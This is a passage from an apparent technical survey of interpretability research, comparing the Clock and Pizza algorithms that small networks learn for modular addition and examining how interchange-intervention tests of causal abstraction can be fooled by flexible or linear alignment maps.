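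*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not find solutions like these. Trained weights can still come very close. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23, with the same input weights for both numbers. Each unit's weights followed a cosine of a single frequency almost perfectly. The output phase was twice the input phase, as the formula above requires when φ and χ are equal.

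### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that trained networks get from the two circles to the answer in at least two ways. They trained one-layer transformers with n = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with uniform attention.

The Clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. It calculates the point at the angle of the sum:

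cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b = cos(θₐ + θ_b)

sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b = sin(θₐ + θ_b)

This requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do that because a head multiplies the content of one position by a weight that depends on another position. With uniform attention, the weights are constant, so the head can only add.

The Pizza therefore adds the two points themselves. At frequency 1 the result is

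Eₐ + E_b = 2 cos(π(a − b)/59) · (cos(π(a + b)/59), sin(π(a + b)/59))

This vector has length |2 cos(π(a − b)/59)|. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the 59 lines for the 59 answers divide the disc into slices. Compare two sums whose answer is 30:

| | 10 + 20 | 0 + 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: point at the angle of the sum | (−1.00, −0.05) | (−1.00, −0.05) |
| Pizza: sum of the two points | (−0.05, 1.72) | (0.001, −0.053) |
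| Length of the Pizza vector | 1.72 | 0.05 |
| Pizza vector after folding | (−1.68, −0.06) | (−0.052, −0.002) |

The two Pizza vectors lie on the same line but point in opposite directions, so the network still has to recognise them as the same answer. Absolute values do this. If the vector is (x, y), the folded vector in the last row is

(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2)

Folding roughly doubles the vector's angle, so opposite directions end up in the same place. A pair of ReLUs can compute each absolute value. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated formulas in trained weights. In one MLP they examined in detail, 44 hidden units together did the folding for a single circle.

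After folding, both vectors for 30 point almost exactly at 30's place on the circle, but one is about 32 times as long as the other. The final scores carry the same imbalance:

Clock score for c = cos(2π(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza score for c = |cos(π(a − b)/59)| · cos(2π(a + b − c)/59)

The extra factor comes from adding the two points before applying any nonlinear operation. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of the points' coordinates that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(π(a − b)/59).

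### Why one circle is not enough

At frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.994. A little noise could erase that lead of 0.006. The Pizza's lead can be even smaller, at about 0.005 for 10 + 20 and 0.00015 for 0 + 30.

Using more circles solves both problems. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Answers that differ by 1 are close together on the circle for frequency 1 but far apart on the circle for frequency 17, where the closest answers differ by 7. A Clock with these three frequencies would give the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer at most 1.94.

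The circles also have different weak pairs. The lengths of the Pizza vector for three sums that equal 30 are:

| Sum | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 17 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 20 | 1.72 | 0.05 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| 0 + 30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 2 + 28 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Each sum is very hard to read from one circle and much easier to read from another. Zhong and colleagues saw this effect when they removed circles from the trained networks. With one circle left, the Pizza network was right on 32.8% of inputs and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, though a footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles. A Clock network reached 100% with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

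### Two tests and a gradual switch

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the point for a and the point for b affect a score in the same way. It is the average cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two points. It should be close to 1 for a Pizza, which adds the points first, so the same change to either point has the same effect. The Clock's multiplication generally makes the gradients differ. Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza, whose scores depend on a − b, and higher for a Clock.

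| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated each main circle of the uniform-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

They then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they ran a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. The type of attention did not determine the result alone, since at a width of 1,024 even a network with fully ordinary attention could become a Pizza, though only after several tries.

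The two algorithms also left many networks unexplained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that met the researchers' standard for a circle. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs are all versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders for several smaller divisors can identify it, provided the divisors share no factors. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and a remainder of 10 after division by 13. One can therefore compute a sum modulo 91 by computing it modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the one number in that range that fits both results.

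Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to use. The networks get a similar effect from their frequencies. At frequency 17, moving 7 places along the number line takes you to the next point on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. A unit that responds most strongly to 30 will therefore respond almost as strongly to 23 and 37, then to 16 and 44. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. (An exact coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder.) The step is 20 at frequency 3 and 4 at frequency 44. Going up to three steps either way from 30 gives:

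- Frequency 3: 10, 11, 29, 30, 31, 49, 50
- Frequency 17: 9, 16, 23, 30, 37, 44, 51
- Frequency 44: 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42

Only 30 is in all three lists. Adding up the circles' scores finds this overlap without any separate step for comparing lists.

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that with m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, if

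m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.5. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of n, and so did the number in trained Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs, except that MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding learned all the available frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer cut the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

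Their main evidence concerns the inputs to hidden units, before the ReLU. In the first MLP layer, nearly all of these had the form

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + χ)

at some frequency. McCracken and colleagues call units of this kind simple neurons. Replacing real units with the fitted formulas usually left accuracy intact. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed terms that depend on a + b. When n was 66, which does have smaller divisors, networks preferred frequencies that gave exact cosets. This supports the comparison with the theorem, although a network often learned only one such frequency and several that did not divide n.

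McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the shared algorithm is a template, and compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with different data structures. In the template, units of several frequencies pick out sets containing the answer, but how a network combines a with b on any one circle is left open. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the Clock from the Pizza by that step. The Chinese Remainder account can therefore be right about the overall algorithm without showing that the Clock and the Pizza carry out this step in the same way.

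### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that networks with uniform attention and networks with ordinary attention both form the Pizza's disc, and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not occur naturally.

Their argument treats all the units with one frequency as a group. Expanding the formula for a simple neuron gives

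cos φ cos θₐ − sin φ sin θₐ + cos χ cos θ_b − sin χ sin θ_b

The phases φ and χ are fixed for each unit, so the whole group depends on a and b only through four numbers: cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These give a position on one circle for a and an independent position on another for b. Together the positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. If every unit has φ = χ, the expression simplifies to

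cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

Now only two numbers matter, the coordinates of the Pizza vector, and they fill a disc. By the theorem, except in cases of probability zero, equal phases give the two-dimensional disc and any other arrangement of phases gives the four-dimensional torus.

The Clock's cos(θₐ + θ_b) can't appear in either case, because it isn't a function of a plus a function of b. But this already follows from the assumption that all units are simple neurons, so the evidence against the Clock comes from measurements of trained networks.

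"Topology" here means the shape made by a group's activations over all pairs of inputs, whereas in "operator topology" it means wiring. Reordering the units or splitting one into two copies changes the wiring but not the shape, so the shape is useful for comparing networks.

The researchers began with a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined one frequency group in each. In both networks, the group formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The same was true of MLP-Add, an MLP that adds the two embeddings before its first layer. In MLP-Concat, an MLP that receives the embeddings side by side, the group formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variation in each of four dimensions.

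The researchers then measured phases in many newly trained networks. A unit responds most strongly to one pair (a, b), and if its phases are equal, that pair has a = b. Recording this pair for every unit gives a distribution for each architecture. They compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the two attention types, the plot caption gives a discrepancy of 0.0237 for the strongest response and 0.0181 for the centre of each unit's activity, but an appendix table for the same plots gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. All four values are small, though the differences between the distributions are statistically significant. The number of networks is also unclear, because the main text describes 703 drawn from four architectures, while the appendix gives 703 of each, which would make 2,812.

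The other new test counts holes. Betti numbers give the number of connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a shape:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated the Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 random seeds for each model. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both attention types mostly formed discs, while MLP-Concat formed a torus. In later layers, the shapes moved towards a circle, the shape of the answers. This agrees with the phase results but is less specific, since any solid blob has the same Betti numbers as a disc. The method also has trouble detecting small holes, and it sometimes identified a shape as a disc when checking by hand showed it was a circle.

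### Does the Clock ever occur?

Zhong and colleagues' two measures still separate the attention types. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated them for their own networks and compared the distributions in the same way as the phases:

| Architectures compared | Strongest responses | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
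| MLP-Add and uniform attention | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| MLP-Concat and uniform attention | 0.20 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

Comparisons make most sense within a column. The gap between the attention types is about an eighth of the largest gap when measured by the strongest responses, but more than half when measured by gradient symmetricity. The main text calls the attention networks and MLP-Add nearly the same, but the appendix concludes from the two older measures that the attention networks are far from plain vector addition.

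The older measures have a weakness of their own. MLP-Concat has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so they would class it as a Clock. Yet it stores a torus and never calculates the angle of the sum before its ReLUs. The squaring units from Gromov's construction show how this can happen. With independent phases, the average score is proportional to cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), exactly like the Clock's. With equal phases, it is proportional to

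cos²(π(a − b)/n) · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

which has the Pizza's dependence on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accordingly read the two measures as tests of whether a network's phases are equal. Both measures look only at how scores respond to the embeddings, so they can't reveal which quantity passes from the attention layer to the MLP.

The claim that the Clock never occurs is still too strong. In networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer units had an extra term that depends on a + b. Only multiplication could have produced that term at that point, so attention was doing a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. They also trained their networks with different settings from those used in 2023, including small batches and a larger share of the data for training. Since Zhong and colleagues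 had found that changes in width and attention could switch the algorithm, a survey of one setting can't rule out the Clock in others.

One of the 2023 results is also hard to reconcile with the disc. When only one circle remained, the ordinary-attention network did equally well at every value of a − b, but a network that just adds two points should do badly when they are nearly opposite. Slightly unequal phases or the extra terms might help explain this, but nobody has shown that either is enough.

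Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and much of the field still uses the older descriptions. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the learned algorithm simply as a clock. Neither offers new evidence on the question. Based on the measurements so far, networks with ordinary attention seem to use mostly the Pizza algorithm, with a small Clock component.

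### Different seeds, different frequencies

In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers from 32 random seeds on addition modulo 59, and 32 more on multiplication. Truong reports that no two networks trained on the same task shared a circuit, which seems to contradict the idea of a single algorithm.

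"Circuit" here means the strengths of the frequencies in a network's embedding. Truong compared these strengths by cosine similarity and counted two networks as sharing a circuit if they scored at least 0.9. The average similarity was between 0.18 and 0.20. This is about what one would expect if each network chose its own few frequencies at random, since two networks that each picked five of the 29 frequencies, with equal strengths, would average 0.17, and with six they would average 0.21. Truong also notes that every pair had some positive similarity, but the measure can't be negative because strengths can't be. A Clock and a Pizza with the same frequencies would count as sharing a circuit, but two Pizzas that differ only in their frequencies would not. Truong acknowledges that the measure is only a proxy for the full circuit.

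The frequencies a network learns depend on its initial weights. He, Wang and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and the one that starts with the best combination of strength and phase alignment prevails. Truong treated each network's weights as one long vector. Giving one network the direction of another's vector partway through training moved its final frequencies towards the other network's. In all 40 recombinations, the frequencies followed the vector's direction, not its length. When Truong used directions in between the two, the network usually switched from one set of frequencies to the other over a narrow range instead of blending them.

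The frequencies can also change long after a network has learned the task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. Schiffman looked for the smallest part of the activation space that the network needed for the task, then fitted a linear map to how the activations there change when a number increases by one. In all three networks the map became a set of rotations when grokking occurred, although the method did not assume rotations. The networks used different rotations, each corresponding to a frequency. After ten times as much training, they had accumulated nearly all 26 possible frequencies, but this did not happen when Schiffman switched off weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

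A penalty on weights can make the representation larger, because spreading a signal across several frequencies reduces the penalty. Suppose the network needs a total signal of 1 and the penalty is the sum of the squared strengths. One frequency of strength 1 gives a penalty of 1, while four of strength 1/4 give 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. Spreading the signal also creates redundancy. In Schiffman's networks, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed before performance collapsed increased greatly.

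Shared frequencies are also weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because frequencies alone don't show whether a network multiplies or adds. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that two MLPs with different activation functions shared two dominant frequencies, and took this to suggest a common solution. A transformer in the same study had an entirely different set. Levine lists which frequencies training selects, and how often, as an open problem.

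### Which quantities have to match

Changing a circle's frequency is close to changing its layout. Multiplying every number by 20, modulo 59, turns the circle for frequency 3 into the circle for frequency 1, and sums stay correct because 20a + 20b = 20(a + b). Each circle therefore does the same job under a different labelling of the numbers. But relabelling changes all of a network's frequencies at once, so there may be no single relabelling that matches one whole network to another. This difference in frequencies matters for editing one of a network's circles, but not for understanding how the network adds.

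The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In the Clock, the angle of the sum exists before the MLP, which only has to pass it on, whereas the Pizza's MLP has to produce that angle. Their first stages take the same inputs and return different quantities, so they are different operators, even though both networks end with the same answers and fit the Chinese Remainder template. By that standard, MLP-Concat runs a third algorithm, since its first stage keeps a and b separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prefer to treat the disc as a flattened torus and count all these networks as one family. That is geometrically accurate, but the flattened disc no longer shows which number was a and which was b, and it nearly loses the answer when the two points are opposite.

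An experiment on a single circle would show the difference. It would run a network on 0 + 30 but replace the state after attention with the state from 10 + 20. In a Clock at frequency 1, nothing should change, because both states contain the same point. In a Pizza, the answer should still be 30, but its lead over the other answers should grow by a factor of about 32.

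## Testing for an algorithm by swapping internal states

The experiment proposed for the Clock and the Pizza is one case of the main test of whether a network implements a specified algorithm. Researchers swap an internal state between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal graph, in which arrows lead to each variable from the variables that determine it.
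2. Choose an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables.
3. Run the network on one input, the base, but give one variable the activations it has on another input, the source.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs match under every possible intervention on the variables. In practice, researchers swap in only states that real inputs produce. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit that this is a weaker requirement.

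Watching the network without intervening is not enough to predict how it will respond to swaps. For a task with images of handwritten digits, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves that any algorithm chosen from observation alone, however many observations there are, mispredicts at least 36% of the swaps for some network that fits the same observations.

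### One swap, worked through

The standard example is hierarchical equality, which asks whether the first two of four items are equal exactly when the last two are. AABB and ABCD both get a "yes", and AABC gets a "no". Psychologists use versions of this task to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

left = (x₁ equals x₂)

right = (x₃ equals x₄)

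answer = (left equals right)

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a hand-built network for this algorithm. If every item is 0 or 1, a slightly simpler version works. Its first layer has four units:

relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂ − x₁), relu(x₃ − x₄), relu(x₄ − x₃)

As in the two-layer XOR network, each pair of units adds up to 1 if its two items differ and to 0 if they are equal. The rest of the network outputs the size of the difference between the two sums, so an output of 0 means "yes". The alignment map reads `left` from the first two units and `right` from the last two. Here is a swap of `left`:

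| Run | Input | First layer | Output | left, right | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 (no) | true, false | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 (no) | false, true | no |
| Base with the source's `left` | | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 (yes) | false, false | yes |

The network passes. This swap is a good test because each input alone produces a "no", so the "yes" can't have been copied from the source's answer.

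The alignment map also specifies where each variable is in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish these locations. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

### Counting the matches

Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers report the proportion that agree, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set of n inputs, it is

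IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, V ← s) = A(b, Z ← s)]

Here b is the base input and s is the source input. N(b, V ← s) is the network's output on b when the units V are set to the activations they have on s, and A(b, Z ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when the matching variable Z is set to the value it has on s. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When there are many inputs, researchers sample pairs instead of trying them all.

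The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 base–source pairs. Swapping both units for `left` gives an IIA of 100%. Swapping only relu(x₁ − x₂) gives the right output for 168 pairs, or 66%, because this unit's activation is zero both when x₁ and x₂ are equal and when they are 0 and 1. This is only 16 points better than swapping nothing, which would score 50%. In half of all pairs, the base and source have the same value of `left`, so the output should not change.

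Although the overall score is 66%, every swap of the single unit succeeds on the twelve inputs whose first pair is not 0, 1. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes looking for such groups of inputs, on which an abstraction holds completely, instead of relying on one overall score. The failures then show what the hypothesis is missing, which here is the second unit.

### Variables spread over several units

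A trained network may not store a variable in any separate set of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping in the source's first input should change the answer from "false" to "true".

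| Run | h₁, h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34, 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Swap h₁ | 0.60, 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Swap along the rotated direction | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Swapping h₁ fails because the first input also contributes to h₂. The last row rotates both states back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates the result forward again. In general, the new state is

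h′ = h_b + RᵀDR(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the base and source states, R is a rotation, and D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation R by performing many swaps and using gradient descent to adjust R until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses how many dimensions each variable gets, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number too.

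Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality, used DAS to look for `left` and `right`, and got an IIA of 100%. No sets of individual units in the same network aligned perfectly with these variables, so someone looking for the hand-built layout would have missed the algorithm. The trained network and the hand-built one share operators but differ in topology. Researchers now use DAS on much larger models, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which concludes that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

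### Carrying a relation or only its ingredients

Even a perfect IIA does not show that the network has already computed the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS again reached 100%, but the subspace it found held separate representations of the two words rather than the relation between them.

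Swapping both words has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation, so the test could not distinguish the two swaps. The same problem arose with the sign of x in the compressed quadrant network. In the hierarchical equality network, by contrast, the representations of `left` and `right` could not be broken down into representations of the items. Under the stricter reading of an operator, that network had carried out the first stage, while the language model had only brought the inputs together.

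### When the alignment map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction requires only that the alignment map be reversible, so that researchers can translate the network's state into the algorithm's variables, change one, and translate back. The map doesn't have to be a rotation, but a more flexible map can do part of the computation itself.

A circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard makes this easy to see. It solves hierarchical equality with two internal parts. One part, d₁, records whether the first pair is equal, but nothing reads it. The other, d₂, works out the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies d₂. Now choose this map:

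left = d₁

right = (d₁ equals d₂)

The second line works because d₂ is true exactly when `left` and `right` are equal. For the base 0, 0, 1, 0 from before, d₁ is true and d₂ is false, so `left` is true and `right` is false. The source 1, 0, 1, 1 has `left` false, so after the swap both variables are false. The map translates this back by setting d₁ to false and d₂ to (left equals right), which is true. The circuit then outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

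Every swap of this kind passes, although no stage of the circuit compares `left` with `right`. The map makes that comparison when it translates the variables back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that maps can do this almost without limit. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer.
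- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, an unrestricted map can align the network with any algorithm for the task and reach an IIA of 100%. The second condition means a hidden state still identifies the input, so a map can look up whatever values the algorithm would have computed. The third ensures that after any swap, some state produces the required output.

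These conditions are plausible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second one, ignoring rounding errors. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every output. So if any map is allowed, a perfect score shows little more than that the network gives the right answers.

### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

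The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding it could be too hard in practice. To see how hard it is, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest assigned individual units to variables, the next was linear (as in DAS), and the most complex were reversible neural networks.

The hierarchical equality experiment used a three-layer network with 16 hidden units per layer. With linear maps, the algorithm with `left` and `right` aligned much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher might conclude that the two variables were available early and that the network had already used them by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were.

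The most complex map also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. But an algorithm that copied the first item to an intermediate variable stayed at about 50% with every type of map, apparently because even the most complex maps in this experiment were too small.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task from the section on split roles, in which a model has to work out who receives something. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learn the task, but even after training they could be aligned with an algorithm that solves it, though less well than before training.

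The complexity of the map needed did change during training. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy on the task began to rise at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer network | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Four-layer network | Nearly perfect apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- or two-layer network | Perfect only later in training |
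| Linear | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy |

Sutter, Minder and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map was detecting what the model had learned while the eight-layer map was solving the task itself, but they say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map may also have learned some of the task, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

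A network might store a variable in a way that only a non-linear map can read, but once such maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complex they may be. This problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Many explanations of one small network

Problems also arise with simple maps. In the exclusive-or experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the maps did little more than assign ranges of activation to 0 and 1. The network described in the first section still had 85 circuits that could each solve the task perfectly alone. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, meaning ways to label their units as logic gates that match the units' activations. The two rival algorithms passed every swap at a total of 159 locations.

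A second network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits with a total of 114,230 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits, and many of the differences are slight. In some, one first-layer unit computes NAND, which is false only when both inputs are 1, and another computes NOR, which is true only when both are 0. A unit in the next layer could then be computing the OR of these two values or just copying the NAND. The two rules differ only when NAND is false and NOR is true, which no input can produce.

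The number of algorithms also needs some care. Of 56 possible formulas for exclusive-or, four passed every swap in this second network, at twelve locations in all. But the four are really two pairs, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the intermediate values turns one member of each pair into the other. That leaves two algorithms. One computes

(A or B) and not (A and B)

One formula computes the same thing as the other, then needlessly combines the result with (A or B) again. So the algorithm was less ambiguous here than you would expect from the number of formulas. Its location is still ambiguous, since even the shorter algorithm fitted in two places.

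As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for one algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

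Nobody can repeat this enumeration on a language model, but Méloux and colleagues took a step toward that scale by training a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit would not settle which explanation is correct, because an explanation with one more unit isn't obviously wrong.

### Linear maps can be fooled too

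The simplest way to keep the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues from applying is to allow only linear maps. This restriction is reasonable because the next layer can easily read a variable that lies along a direction, and because Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained language model in which a causal variable has turned out to be non-linear. But a linear map would miss variables that are stored non-linearly, as in some small recurrent networks they cite. These networks learned to repeat sequences, and they use the direction of a vector for the symbol and its length for the symbol's position.

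Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how this happens with an absurd rule of grammar, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". No competent English model follows this rule. But suppose two numbers in its hidden state are

- g, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and which the later layers ignore when choosing the verb
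- n, which is −1 for a singular subject, and which makes the model write "are" when it is positive

"The man" then has the state (−1, −1), and "the woman" has (1, −1). The linear map (g, n − g) turns these into (−1, 0) for the man and (1, −2) for the woman. Swapping the woman's first coordinate into the man's state gives (1, 0). Mapping this back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model outputs "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose it.

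Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

They found the gender rule in Pythia-1B with a map that rotates the state and then applies a linear map to two of the coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. The swaps made the verb form that the rule predicts much more likely. Nobody would seriously propose this rule, so a case that looked plausible is more worrying.

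That case is the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers, which Mueller and colleagues had proposed as a variable in a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add to 11, so there is a carry. If we swap in the carry value from 18 + 11 = 29, where there is no carry, the answer should fall to 81. Searching with rotations failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but searching with the slightly more flexible map found it.

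Three pieces of evidence suggest that it was a parasite. First, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved states around in the two dimensions that the map had found. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while movement in a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. Second, removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions gave an average of 99.12%. Third, the same carry information could be linked to changes in the answer other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need.

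The small effect of removal is not decisive, because other parts of the network can compensate for what was removed (self-repair). The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama, because the model could store one non-linearly.

In an earlier dispute about similar cases, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a swap can combine a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive, creating an effect the network never produces by itself. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so such overlap alone doesn't make a result false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead attribute the problem to joining two directions that the network uses independently. Their explanation fits the gender example better, but they acknowledge that "independently" is hard to define inside a network.

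### Complexity, new inputs and random networks

Another response is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the activations. Proposed remedies included control tasks that measure how much a probe can memorise, graphs of accuracy against complexity, and scores based on how briefly the probe and its errors can be described. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, none of these settled the debate. Even with a penalty, researchers must decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

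People can more easily agree that a map should work on new inputs. In the name task, the perfect scores came from new sentences containing names that had appeared in training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to identify the giver. Holding out whole categories of input, such as names, is therefore a much stronger test than holding out random examples.

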